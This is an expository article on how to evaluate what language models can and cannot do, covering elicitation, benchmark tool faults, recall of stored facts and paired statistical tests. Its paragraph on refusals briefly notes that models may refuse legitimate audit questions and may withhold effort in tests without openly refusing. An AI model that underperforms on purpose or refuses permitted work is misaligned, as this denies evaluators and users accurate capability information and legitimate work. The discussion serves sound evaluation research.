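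For the deleted-file question, the company could move the approval from 14:10 to 14:05, which changes the right answer from "yes" to "no". It could also rename the price list without changing the answer. A model that answers "no" to every version is probably not comparing the times.

But a model that compared the times very badly might also answer "no" every time, and the test cannot distinguish it from a model that never tried. Harding and Sharadin accept that behaviour alone does not settle the explanation, and that evaluators may have to look inside the model. The test's weakness matters because their procedure discards the answers on which the model did not try. An evaluator who discards most of the failures this way could credit the model with a capability based on a few questions, which Harding and Sharadin warn against.

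They also discuss a model trained so thoroughly against producing hate speech that no prompt could make it try. Perhaps it would still succeed if it tried, but most people would say the training had removed the ability. One amendment they consider is to count only actions the model has a real chance of taking.

#### How reliable is reliable enough

A program that picked words at random would occasionally produce a correct answer, so success has to be repeatable to show a capability. Harding and Sharadin do not set a single threshold for how often a model must succeed, because that depends on what is at stake. One success may be enough to worry about if the task is harmful, while a company that relies on an auditor model needs it to be right nearly every time.

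*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) uses two thresholds to describe whether a model can solve a question. Let *P*(*q*) be the probability that the model solves question *q* within a fixed computing budget. The model practically never solves *q* if *P*(*q*) is below some tiny number ε, and solves it reliably if *P*(*q*) is at least δ. Many questions fall between the two. With δ = 0.9, a model that orders the events correctly in 60% of attempts has not shown a reliable capability, but saying it can't do the task would be misleading. The auditor should choose δ before seeing the results and report the success rate as well as the verdict.

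### Failures caused by the set-up

Evaluators call a failure spurious if it has an easy fix and little to do with the capability they are testing, such as when a bug cuts off the end of the instructions. A failure is real if it has no obvious fix, such as when the model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical idea. Some real failures may not prove that the model lacks the capability, because a much better set-up might still overcome them.

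One way to tell a spurious failure from a real one is to ask whether the same fix would work on other tasks. Adding today's date to every prompt is a general fix, whereas a hint that helps with only one question gives away part of the answer. Some failures fall in between. For example, a model that checks every step may do well on short tasks but run out of budget on long ones, so correcting the habit would help on long tasks and hurt on short ones. A careful evaluator fixes spurious failures wherever they appear and runs the task again. For real failures, the evaluator tries to improve the set-up on practice tasks, then counts any that remain on the final test against the model.

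**Answer format.** Some image-recognition networks, which can only choose from a fixed list of labels, give patterns of visual noise seemingly absurd labels such as "crossword puzzle". In an experiment Firestone describes, people who had to choose from a few of the same labels for the same patterns agreed with the networks more often than chance would predict. A format can also cause trouble after the model has answered. If a grading program accepts only the word "yes", it will mark "The deletion came three minutes too early" as wrong.

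**Token limits.** Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and evaluators usually cap the number a model may use. A model that reaches the cap halfway through a problem fails, even if it could have solved the problem with more tokens. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) compare this to testing a human expert under severe time pressure.

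Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and a model may also refuse a legitimate audit question that resembles one. Harding and Sharadin argue that this training mostly changes how often a model tries and has little effect on how often it succeeds when it does try. Their evidence is that a little further training or a suitable prompt can undo the refusals. An auditor can therefore learn very little about a model's capability from a refusal. A model may also withhold effort in a test without openly refusing.

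An agent can choose the right action and still fail because the tool does not work as described. This is hard for the agent to notice, and benchmark designers have missed it too.

### An audit of the tools in agent benchmarks

In September 2026, Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang, in *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?*, compared the descriptions of 34 tools in four benchmarks for AI agents with the tools' code. Each tool is supposed to change something in a simulated environment, such as a booking or a bank payment. The researchers confirmed seven faults in tools and one in a grading method.

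The clearest case is MedAgentBench, which tests agents on simulated patient records. When an agent sends a request to add something to a record, the software replies that it has accepted and executed the request, but no code in the benchmark makes the change. The designers chose this simplification and described it in their paper, but nothing the agent reads mentions it. The grading program then looks for the success message and checks the contents of the request. The 12 models in the published results scored between 0 and 71.33% on these tasks. These scores measure how often a model sent the right request, not whether it changed a record.

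A careful agent might read the record back and find the entry missing. It could then send the request again or report that it had failed. An auditor who trusted the success message would think the agent was confused, even though it had understood the record correctly. Bellibatlu and colleagues do not estimate how often this happens. They found a similar problem in AgentDojo, a benchmark about the security of agents. According to its tool for cancelling calendar events, a cancelled event will no longer appear, but the event still shows up in the calendar's listings.

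Another fault affected tau2-bench, which simulates customer service. A tool for adding mobile data is supposed to work only on active phone lines, but someone had disabled that check in the code. The researchers built 1,120 sequences of actions in which an agent adds data to a suspended line. The benchmark's grader passed all of them, then failed all of them once the researchers repaired the tool to block suspended lines. None of the benchmark's own reference solutions runs into this fault, so the experiment shows only that the grader can reward the wrong behaviour. It doesn't measure how often that happens.

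The audit does not show how common such faults are, because the researchers picked some of the benchmarks and tools for faults they already knew about. The exception is AgentDojo, where they checked all 25 tools that change stored data and found that at least five did not match their descriptions. They do not claim that any particular published score is wrong. But repeating a test will not reveal a broken tool, because it will still be broken on the next run. Someone has to check what the tool did to the stored data.

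### Testing a claim of inability

Once the set-up works, an evaluator who suspects that a model lacks a capability should try hard to prove the suspicion wrong through elicitation. The main methods are more attempts, more thinking, better tools and fine-tuning, which is a short period of extra training.

#### More attempts and more thinking

McFadyen and colleagues, most of them at the British government's AI Security Institute, measured the effect of the first two. They ran six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 on five benchmarks, and added earlier results from two cybersecurity tests. On the five benchmarks, each model could use 5 to 30 million tokens per run and submit up to 999 answers. When a run grew too long for the model to read at once, the model summarised the earlier part and carried on.

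McFadyen and colleagues let models use up to 5 million tokens on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, compared with 64,000 in a typical published test. Scores kept rising well beyond the usual budget on this benchmark, on the mathematics problems of FrontierMath and on the command-line tasks of TerminalBench. Some other benchmarks gained less. Newer models usually scored higher at the large budgets, where they solved harder tasks, so a small fixed budget may understate their abilities more than those of older models. Letting models submit more than one answer helped on all five benchmarks.

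In half of the runs, the software told the model whether each answer was correct. This made the most difference on Humanity's Last Exam and on SWE-Bench Pro, the coding benchmark in which OpenAI later found many faulty tasks. Such feedback shows what a model can achieve with a reliable checker, but it also supplies information, since a model told that "no" is wrong on a yes-or-no question can answer "yes" without any skill. In the other half, the software confirmed only that it had saved the answer, which is a better test of whether the model can find its own mistakes.

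More tokens do not always help. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) tracked the token use of agents that train other models. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, the score rose by 51.8 points in the first half of the token budget and by only 9.8 in the second. On harder tasks, the agents stopped improving. An agent that lacked the right strategy at the start spent its extra tokens refining the wrong one. *Where Should a Stuck Agent Spend Its Next Tokens?* (2026) concludes from earlier research that models rarely correct themselves without an outside signal, and that letting them repair their own work brings only modest gains when compared with alternatives with the same budget.

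If a larger token budget no longer raises the score, the model may have reached its limit, or the set-up may be keeping it from using the extra tokens well. To tell which, the evaluator has to change something other than the budget.

#### Better tools and scaffolds

A scaffold is the software around a model that controls what input the model receives, which tools it can call and how its work is divided into steps. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) compared three scaffolds on 139 questions that require web searches, files and several steps of reasoning. In the simplest, the model alternates between reasoning and acting. In another, the same model serves as planner, actor and rater. In the third, the model writes a full plan before acting.

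For Claude Opus 4.7, accuracy on the harder questions differed by 28 percentage points between the best and the worst scaffold, excluding attempts spoiled by a software fault. When Starace counted those attempts as wrong answers, the gap shrank to 14 points, because the fault mainly affected the two better scaffolds. For GPT-5.5, the gap was only 6 points.

Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on their scaffolds, but the results did not support this. The simplest scaffold came with a different set of tools, which may explain some of the gap. Starace also cites a 2025 study by Pimpale and colleagues, in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified with little elicitation and 62.2% with a lot, so an evaluation with little elicitation would have missed almost half of what the model could do.

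#### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning is harder to interpret because it changes the weights, and Harding and Sharadin regard the result as a different model. They still accept it as indirect evidence about the original. A model that succeeds after very little extra training, compared with its original training, probably had the capability already, while a great deal of extra training may have taught it something new. Harding and Sharadin suggest that the amount of computing needed could measure how hard a capability is to draw out, but they leave that to future work.

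For the deleted-file question, the company could fine-tune the model on a few dozen invented timelines and then test it on others. The test timelines should have different dates, events and wording, or the model might succeed by repeating patterns from the examples.

### What repeated failures can establish

Suppose the model tries the question 20 times and fails every time. Let *p* be its chance of success on each attempt. If the attempts are independent, the chance of *n* failures in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which such a run of failures would have only a 5% chance of happening:

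*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

For *n* = 20, this gives 1 − 0.05^0.05 ≈ 0.139, or about 14%.

| Failures in a row, with no success | 95% upper bound on the chance of success per attempt |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |

Twenty failures are therefore compatible with a model that succeeds about 14% of the time. That would be far too unreliable for an auditor model that answers once. It could still be useful, or dangerous, where someone can check the answers and keep trying, since the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts would be about 95%.

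The calculation depends on the attempts being independent. If the sampling settings make the model produce the same text every time, 20 attempts give no more information than one. If a broken tool ruins every attempt, the bound applies only to the model with that broken tool. Twenty attempts at one question give a bound on the success rate for that question. If the evaluator instead makes one attempt at each of 20 questions drawn at random from a larger set, the bound applies to the average success rate across the set, and the model might still answer a few questions in the set correctly every time.

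The same arithmetic works for successes. Twenty correct answers in 20 attempts put the 95% lower bound on the success rate at about 86%. But a reliable success is more conclusive than a reliable failure, because a model has a capability if it succeeds reliably under just one suitable set of conditions. After a reliable failure in one set-up, another prompt, tool or budget might still bring out a success. Starace notes that METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI agents can complete, treats its published results as reasonable lower bounds for this reason.

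A success also has to be genuine. A model that guesses at random on yes-or-no questions has less than a one-in-a-million chance of getting 20 right in a row. But if the right answer is always "yes", a model that says "yes" to everything will get all 20. The evaluator needs some cases where the approval came before the deletion and some where it came after, and a grader that checks what actually happened.

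Repeated failure in one set-up doesn't prove that a model would fail in every other. The case for inability grows stronger if the failure remains after the evaluator removes possible obstacles, as it did when researchers gave Nim Chimpsky sign language. Suppose the company's model answers other questions about the same two documents correctly, but still puts the events in the wrong order when it has a free choice of answer, a large token budget and a better scaffold. Inability is then the best explanation, though the company will have to reconsider it if a little fine-tuning fixes the problem.

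## Facts a model has stored but cannot recall

The agent's log in the deleted-file case contains the command `unlink`. Suppose the auditor model doesn't recognise this as a deletion and reports that the agent deleted nothing. Someone then gives the same model the opening of a tutorial, cut off just before it explains `unlink`, and the model correctly writes that the command removes a file. The fact was stored in the model's weights, but the model did not recall it when reading the log.

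A model that had never learned the command would have written the same report. To call the mistake a recall failure, an auditor needs separate evidence that the weights hold the fact. That evidence can come from the model's answers to other prompts, its internal activity, or its training data.

### Testing storage and recall separately

Calderon and colleagues, at Google Research and the Technion, published a method in February 2026 that uses only a model's answers. They took their facts from Wikipedia, which developers very probably include in their training data. One fact they tested is that three former members of the group Friends Again formed the Scottish band Love and Money with the bassist Bobby Paterson.

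1. The model receives the article's text up to the point just before Paterson's name and has to continue it. In a second version, the text ends with a question asking for the bassist's name, because chat models sometimes continue a text without stating the fact.
2. The model then answers four questions without the article. Two "direct" questions ask for the bassist, one in wording close to the article's and one in everyday language. Two "reverse" questions name the bassist and ask for the band.
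3. The model responds to each of these six prompts eight times, and a grader model marks the responses. The grade for prompt *q* is *g*(*q*) = *c* / (*c* + *i*), where *c* is the number of correct responses and *i* the number of incorrect ones. Responses too vague to mark do not count.
4. The model passes a prompt if *g*(*q*) > 0.5. It "encodes" the fact, meaning that its weights hold it, if it passes at least one of the two prompts with the article's text. It "knows" the fact if it passes all four questions.
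5. The model answers the four questions again with thinking, which means that it writes out intermediate steps before its answer. The prompts in step 1 never allow thinking, because the model might then work out an answer that it had not stored.

Calderon and colleagues require one success for encoding, because one is enough to show that the model has stored the fact. They require four for knowledge, because a model with knowledge of a fact should still answer correctly when the wording or direction of the question changes. They use the results to sort each fact into one of five profiles. The table gives the percentage of facts in each profile for three of the models.

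| Profile | Encoded? | Known? | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | Yes | Yes, without thinking | 72.2 | 61.6 | 36.2 |
| Recall with thinking | Yes | Only with thinking | 14.9 | 21.5 | 8.6 |
| Recall failure | Yes | No | 10.9 | 12.2 | 31.6 |
| Encoding failure | No | No | 1.6 | 4.0 | 23.1 |
| Inference without encoding | No | Only with thinking | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

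The full benchmark, WikiProfile, has 2,150 facts, and 13 models from Google and OpenAI gave about 4.5 million responses to it. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 encoded 98% and 95% of the facts, but without thinking they failed to recall 26% and 34%. Thinking recovered more than half of these. Across all models trained to think, it recovered 40 to 65% of the facts that a model had encoded but could not recall directly. Most of the strongest models' remaining errors were recall failures.

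Calderon and colleagues also conclude that making a model larger improves what it stores more than what it can recall. In the Gemma 3 family, encoding failures fell from 85% of facts in the smallest model to 23% in the largest, while recall failures rose from 13% to 32%. Recall failures rose because the largest model had stored far more facts that it could fail to recall. As a share of encoded facts, they fell from about 90% to about 41%, so recall also improved considerably.

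### Rare facts and reversed questions

Recall was worse for obscure facts. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of the facts from the least-visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages and 99.5% of those from the most-visited fifth. Without thinking, it recalled 63.3% of the encoded facts in the first group and 84.6% in the second.

Recall also depends on the direction of the question. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) reported in *The Reversal Curse* that models trained on "A is B" fail to learn "B is A". *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024) describes how they fine-tuned models on sentences about invented celebrities, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". When given the description, the models were no more likely to produce the name than a random word.

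Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) note in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* that the problem persists even after ordinary training on trillions of tokens, because many facts appear only rarely. When they trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping names and other chosen phrases intact, the models did much better on reversed questions.

Calderon and colleagues argue that an ordinary model doesn't store facts in only one direction, because the models in their study could often recognise an answer that they couldn't produce. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of encoded facts on direct questions and 74% on reverse ones. When the questions came with four options, reverse questions were easier than direct ones for nine of the 13 models and about equally hard for the other four.

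However, multiple choice lets a model eliminate wrong options. The reverse question about Bobby Paterson mentions "three former members of Friends Again" and offers Friends Again as a wrong option, which a model can rule out from the question's wording alone. Facts about the invented celebrities may also differ from facts on Wikipedia, because Berglund and colleagues controlled the order of every sentence about the celebrities, whereas a model's training data may mention a real band and its bassist in both orders.

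### Why thinking helps

It is not obvious why thinking helps with a question like this, which needs no chain of reasoning. Part of the explanation may be that thinking makes the answers more varied, so that at least one is more likely to be right. But variety alone would not explain why thinking also made correct answers more consistent in the models trained to think. The Gemma models had no such training and were only prompted to think. With thinking, they got more questions right at least once in eight attempts, but fewer right nearly every time.

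Calderon and colleagues believe that thinking mainly helps a model find facts it has stored. Their evidence is that thinking recovered 40 to 65% of the facts that had passed the encoding test, but at most about 20% of those that had failed it. The comparison is imprecise for the best models because so few facts failed the test (only about 40 for Gemini 3 Pro).

Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, also found that thinking brings out single facts that a model would otherwise almost never produce. But a model that invents facts while thinking is more likely to give a wrong answer. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) tested four reasoning models with and without an explicit instruction to think step by step, and concluded that by default they do not reason in the way that best helps them recall facts. Further training that rewarded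 correct answers improved this reasoning.

### How far to trust the encoding test

A model may be able to guess a fact from the text around it. Calderon and colleagues tried to screen out guessable answers, for example by rejecting "South Africa" as the completion of "Airlink is based in Johannesburg". The smallest Gemma model saw the same passages and passed the encoding test on only 14% of facts, so a weak model can rarely guess the answer from the passage, though a stronger model might do so more often.

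Facts from after a model's knowledge cutoff would make a useful control, because a model that completes them correctly is probably guessing. WikiProfile contains at least one candidate, a question about which institution received the fossil "Apex" on loan in December 2024, six months after the cutoff that OpenAI states for GPT-4.1. A model could easily guess the answer, the American Museum of Natural History.

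The definitions also create part of the gap between encoding and knowledge. Suppose a model passes each prompt independently with probability 0.9. It will pass at least one of the two encoding prompts 99% of the time (1 − 0.1²), but all four questions only 66% of the time (0.9⁴). It would seem unable to recall about a third of what it had stored, even though every prompt was equally easy.

This example exaggerates the effect because real prompts about the same fact are not independent. The results for GPT-5 give a better estimate. Without thinking, GPT-5 passed all four questions for about 65% of its encoded facts and both direct questions for 83%. An auditor who asks only direct questions would count 17% of encoded facts as recall failures instead of 35%. Most of the difference comes from the reverse questions, since wording had no significant effect in 104 statistical tests.

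Several other checks support the main result:

- Encoding stayed high in the strongest models when Calderon and colleagues raised the pass mark from 0.5 to 0.99, and recall failures still made up a large share of errors.
- A second grader, based on GPT-5, agreed with the original Gemini grader on 98.2% of 4,160 responses.
- Reverse questions remained harder when the analysis included facts that a model had not encoded, and when it compared only answers of the same type, such as people or places.
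- The researchers examined 237 facts for which all four of their leading models had failed the same question, and removed 43 as faulty. In a further sample of 50 facts that three of the four models got wrong, they found three errors.

None of these checks shows that the results apply outside Wikipedia, which covers relatively prominent facts. An auditor can't assume that a model has stored 95% of the rules in a specialist manual.

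### Supplying the start of the answer

Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, gave 16 open models only the first token of the correct answer, which reveals less than a whole passage, and let them continue. They excluded single-token answers. The hint corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors on English questions, depending on the model. A random first token lowered accuracy.

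The hint worked best when the model had already ranked the correct first token highly. It corrected about two-thirds of errors when that token had been the model's second to fifth choice, and fewer than a third when that token had ranked below the top thousand.

Even a one-token hint contains information, so Sok and colleagues do not treat a corrected answer as proof that the model had stored the fact. They compared how confidently models continued from a correct start and from a wrong start that led to the same type of answer and had seemed equally likely beforehand. The models continued the correct start more confidently, which suggests that they recognised it. Without help, they rarely found it because they preferred a wrong one. The models could also correct most of the errors that the hint corrected when they reasoned without it.

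### Reading the model's internal states

Another approach looks at the numbers a model computes while it processes a question and a proposed answer. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) used it in *Inside-Out* to look for hidden knowledge, meaning knowledge that is present in a model but does not show in its output. Three of them later worked on the WikiProfile study, so the two lines of evidence are not fully independent.

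They asked three small open models about 1,700 questions on people's spouses, the makers of products, record labels and the authors of books. For each question they collected 1,000 sampled answers and added the correct one if it was missing. They then scored the candidates in several ways and measured knowledge as

*K* = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer).

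Some scores used only the model's output, such as the probability that it would write a given answer or call that answer true. The internal score came from a probe, a simple classifier the researchers had trained on other questions to tell right answers from wrong ones using the model's activations.

One question is which company makes the Volvo B58. It is a bus from Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. In an example with two correct and four incorrect candidate answers, there are eight pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. Ranking the candidates by the model's probability of writing each one put "BMW" first and ordered only three pairs correctly, so *K* = 3/8. The probe ordered all eight correctly. The model never wrote "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 attempts, although it sometimes wrote "Volvo".

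On average, the probe measured 40% more knowledge than the best output-based score, with a gap ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. In 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. By the formula for repeated failures, 1,000 failures imply a chance of success below 0.3% per attempt, so an auditor who relied on sampling would reasonably conclude that the model lacked the fact.

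This evidence has limits too. A probe can show that the model's internal numbers distinguish the right answer from wrong ones once someone has supplied the right answer, which is closer to recognition than to recall. A failed probe does not prove that the model lacks the fact, because a better probe might find it. Gekhman and colleagues tested only models with 7 to 9 billion weights because the method needs so much computation. The method also requires access to the model's internals, which an outside auditor of GPT-5 does not have.

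### Searching the training data

If the training data are public, an auditor can check whether the model had a chance to learn the fact. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a search tool for the OLMo models, whose training data the Allen Institute for AI publishes in full. The largest model's data contain 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. In about 4.5 seconds, the tool finds passages in the data that match parts of a model's answer word for word. To investigate a wrong answer, an auditor would instead search for a statement of the correct answer.

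A match shows that the fact was in the training data, but not that the model stored it. Liu and colleagues warn against treating a matching document as the cause of what a model writes. A search without a match is weaker evidence still, since the data may state the fact in other words. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) shows this weakness of exact matching in code. When researchers renamed variables and functions, OLMoTrace, which relies on exact matching, ranked the true source far worse than a competing method did for pieces longer than 15 tokens.

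An older method is less sensitive to wording. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted the training documents that mention both the subject of a question and its answer, and found that accuracy depended on this count. But a document can mention both Oasis and the Boardwalk club without stating that the band played its first gig there. A low count and a wrong answer also don't show that the model failed to store the fact, because Gemini 3 Pro often failed to recall obscure facts it had encoded.

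The search is most useful when combined with a test of the model. If the data state a fact and the model cannot complete even the original passage, the model probably never stored the fact, or stored it too weakly to use. If the model completes the passage but a thorough search finds no source, the model may have guessed.

### Whether a recall failure counts as missing information

The right label for a recall failure depends on the remedy being considered. If the company is deciding what to put in the prompt, it can treat the failure as missing information, because a line saying that `unlink` deletes a file should help whether the model never learned the command or failed to recall it.

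The model has already stored the information about `unlink`, so instead of adding training documents about it, a developer would train the model to recall better or let it think before it answers. Reverse training falls somewhere between adding documents and improving recall, since it presents the same facts in a different order.

If the model reliably recognises `unlink` only when it thinks before answering, the company also has to check whether its auditing tool allows that.

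## Experiments that change what the model is given

When the auditor model fails to recognise `unlink`, the company can add the command's manual page to the prompt and ask again. If the model now reports the deletion, the missing fact probably caused the first mistake. Testers make the same comparison on a set of questions to find out how often missing information causes mistakes.

### The same questions with and without the material

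In the closed-book condition, the model has only the question and what its weights store. In the full-information condition, it also receives all the material it needs to answer. The wording of the question, the token limit, the sampling settings and the grading stay the same.

Suppose the company uses published manuals to write 200 short-answer questions about the software on its servers. Its model answers each question once from memory and once with the relevant manual pages in the prompt. The results below are invented.

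| | Right with the manual | Wrong with the manual | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right from memory | 74 | 6 | 80 |
| Wrong from memory | 76 | 44 | 120 |
| Total | 150 | 50 | 200 |

The model scores 40% from memory and 75% with the manual. Comparing the answers question by question shows that the manual corrected 76 of the 120 closed-book failures, or 63%, and left 44. The company needs this comparison because the two scores would be the same if the manual had corrected 70 failures and spoiled no right answers, or corrected all 120 and spoiled 50.

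The company then gives the model more tokens for thinking on those 44 questions, with the manual still in the prompt, and the model gets 20 right. An engineer checks the other 24 and finds 9 that can't be answered from the manual pages, for example because the pages describe a different version of the software. That leaves 15 failures, or 12.5% of the original 120. These are the best candidates for a missing capability, although the company should still try other prompts and tools.

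The company would have done better to check first whether all 200 questions were answerable. A model sometimes guesses the expected answer to an unanswerable question, so some of the questions it got right may be faulty too. If the company drops only the 9 faulty questions that the model failed, the full-information score rises from 75% to 79%, which overstates the model's performance.

Some answers would have changed without any help, because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. The company can measure this by asking the 120 failed questions again from memory. If the model gets 10 right on the second attempt, the number of successes due to the manual is closer to 66 than 76. The 20 successes with extra thinking need a similar control, with the model retrying the 44 questions under the old token limit.

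### Testing whether the gain is real

The same questions appear in both conditions, so the right statistical test is a paired one, usually McNemar's test. It leaves out the 118 questions on which the two results agree and uses the 82 on which they differ. If the manual made no difference, each of those 82 changes would be equally likely to go in either direction, like a coin toss, and the chance of a split at least as uneven as 76 to 6 would be about 1.6 in 10 million billion. With only six differing questions, a 5 to 1 split would be much weaker evidence, because a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 22% of the time.

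The size of the gain matters as well. Let *b* be the number of questions that the model got right only with the manual, *c* the number it got right only without it, and *n* the total. The gain and its standard error are

gain = (*b* − *c*) / *n*,

standard error = √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)² / *n*) / *n*.

With *b* = 76, *c* = 6 and *n* = 200, the gain is 35 percentage points and the standard error 3.8, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 28 to 42 points. Treating the two runs as separate sets of questions would give a wider interval, from 26 to 44.

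A paired bootstrap gives a similar interval without the formula. A program draws 200 questions at random from the set, allowing repeats, and calculates the gain. It does this a thousand times and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the gains. Each question's two results have to stay together in every draw. *Auditing the Audit* (Li, Fan and Zhuang, 2026) lists drawing them separately as one of five faults that can distort an audit unnoticed, because it breaks the link between the two answers.

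### Why the order of the aids matters

The company added the manual first and the thinking second. It therefore credited the manual with every question that the manual could fix, including any that extra thinking would have fixed on its own. To avoid favouring one aid, a tester has to try all four combinations. Suppose a separate test gives these accuracies:

| | Normal thinking | Extra thinking |
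|---|---|---|
| No material | 40% | 55% |
| Material | 75% | 85% |

The material adds 35 points when it comes first (75 − 40) and 30 when it comes after the thinking (85 − 55), an average of 32.5. The thinking adds 15 points when it comes first and 10 when it comes second, an average of 12.5. The two averages add up to the whole gain of 45 points. Game theorists call this average over all possible orders the Shapley value, and use it to divide a joint gain among the people who produced it.

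Here each aid adds less once the other is in place, because either one is enough for some questions. An aid can also add more when it comes second. If each alone raised accuracy from 40% to 45% and both together raised it to 85%, each would add 5 points if introduced first and 40 if introduced second. The average of 22.5 points would be a poor guide to what either aid does alone. For a company whose tool already uses extra thinking, the relevant figure is the 30 points that the material would add, not the average.

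*Demystifying Scientific Problem-Solving in LLMs by Probing Knowledge and Reasoning* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) covers all four combinations in a study of science questions. The researchers had DeepSeek-R1 work through each question and then turn its reasoning into a list of self-contained facts, which they gave to smaller models before the question. They also trained versions of the smaller models on worked mathematics solutions, which could improve their reasoning without teaching them any science. As a baseline, they gave each model a list of facts from its own reasoning.

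The table gives the accuracies on GPQA, a set of multiple-choice questions written for graduate-level scientists.

| Model | Own facts | DeepSeek-R1's facts | Mathematics training, own facts | Mathematics training, DeepSeek-R1's facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 34.2% | 47.2% | 39.5% | 53.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.1% | 43.6% | 36.2% | 53.8% |

DeepSeek-R1's facts raised Qwen's score by about 13 points before the training and 14 after it, while the training raised it by about 5 points without the facts and 6 with them. For Llama, the facts added 14.5 points before the training and 17.6 after it, and the training added 7.1 points without the facts and 10.2 with them. The facts helped both models more than the training did, whichever came first. Each helped slightly more when the model already had the other, but these differences are not much larger than the variation between repeated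 runs.

### Whether added knowledge was missing knowledge

The small models may already have known DeepSeek-R1's facts, because a model can apparently improve when given facts it has stored. In another experiment, Li and colleagues gave the original Qwen model the facts that its mathematics-trained version had brought up. Its accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a broader set of exam questions, was 63.7%, compared with 59.0% with its own facts. Yet the original model had apparently stored these facts already. When the researchers tested facts of this kind with separate short questions, the original model scored 82.5% and the trained version 81.5%.

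The training therefore seems to have helped the model bring up the right facts, with little effect on what it had stored. A list of relevant facts can help in the same way, by correcting a recall failure. It also leaves the model less of the problem to solve, because without the list the model has to decide which of the many facts it knows are relevant. Li and colleagues concede that this may explain part of the improvement from DeepSeek-R1's facts.

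A small experiment in finance raises the same difficulty. In *FinEval-KR*, Dou, Shen and colleagues (2025) wrote 200 problems that each need one formula. In one, an investor puts 50,000 yuan into a fund at the beginning of 2022, and the fund is worth 67,000 yuan on 7 April 2025. The task is to find the annual growth rate, and the problem includes three figures that are not needed, such as the fund's dividend yield.

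The models first answered the questions without help, then with a list of the variables they needed and their values, and finally with the formula as well.

| Model | Question only | With variables | With variables and formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 58.0% | 72.4% | 85.9% |
| GPT-4o | 64.5% | 80.5% | 92.5% |

Dou and colleagues conclude that a lack of knowledge is often the root cause of failure, but of the information added to the prompt, only the formula is clearly knowledge that the question leaves out. The formula accounts for 13.5 points of Qwen's gain and 12 of GPT-4o's. The investor's question already contains the starting and final values, so listing them does part of the reading task without adding any financial knowledge. The list also gives the number of years as 3, although the dates are about 3.3 years apart, which reveals how years are counted in the answer key.

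Dou and colleagues call these accuracies "cumulative". If this means that a question solved in one condition still counts as solved in the next, the figures could not fall, and they would hide any cases where the added text turned a correct answer into a wrong one. GPT-4o's remaining errors (7.5%) are easier to interpret, since it had the question, the values and the formula and still got the answer wrong.

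*Fact, Fetch, and Reason* (Krishna et al., 2024) introduced FRAMES, a benchmark of 824 questions that each need between two and 15 Wikipedia articles. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered about 41% correctly from memory, 66% with a multi-step search and 73% with all the necessary articles in the prompt. Search therefore produced most of the improvement that supplying the articles did, and the model still got about a quarter of the questions wrong when it had every article it needed. The model is long out of date, but the comparison separates failures of search from failures to use what the search finds.

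### Attributing each failure to a cause

Average scores can't show why a model failed a particular question. For the main part of their study, Dou and colleagues designed a procedure that assigns a cause to each failure. They used 9,782 Chinese-language finance questions that OpenAI's o1 had written from textbooks.

1. The model answers a question, and a grader model compares its working with a reference solution. The grader identifies the first wrong step and the knowledge that would have prevented it.
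2. The model receives that knowledge and answers again.
3. If the new answer is right, or its first mistake comes later than before, the grader attributes the original failure to missing knowledge. If the mistake is still at the same step, the grader attributes it to reasoning.

Finance experts checked the grader, Qwen2.5 72B, and found it had attributed 93% of the errors correctly. When the researchers asked o1 to find the cause, without dividing the task into steps, only 20% of its attributions were correct.

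The study reports a "knowledge score", the share of all the distinct facts and methods in the questions that did not figure in a knowledge failure. It also reports a "reasoning score", the share of correct answers after removing the knowledge failures from the total:

*R* = *C* / (*N* − *K*),

where *C* is the number of correct answers, *N* the number of questions and *K* the number of knowledge failures. Since accuracy is *A* = *C* / *N*, the share of questions that ended in a knowledge failure is *K* / *N* = 1 − *A* / *R*. For GPT-4o, this is 1 − 0.685/0.807, or about 15% of all questions. It got 31.5% of all questions wrong, so missing knowledge accounts for about 48% of its errors. The last column of the table gives the results of this calculation for five of the 18 models.

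| Model | Accuracy | Knowledge score | Reasoning score | Errors attributed to missing knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87.5% | 96.3% | 92.3% | 42% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 87.0% | 95.2% | 93.5% | 53% |
| GPT-4.1 | 82.6% | 95.2% | 90.6% | 51% |
| GPT-4o | 68.5% | 90.2% | 80.7% | 48% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 28.3% | 75.3% | 39.7% | 40% |

Dou and colleagues note that the best models have similar knowledge scores, and conclude that knowledge is no longer their main limitation. The last column does not support this very well, because missing knowledge still accounts for around half of those models' errors. A model can have a high knowledge score and still fail many questions because it lacks a few facts that those questions all require.

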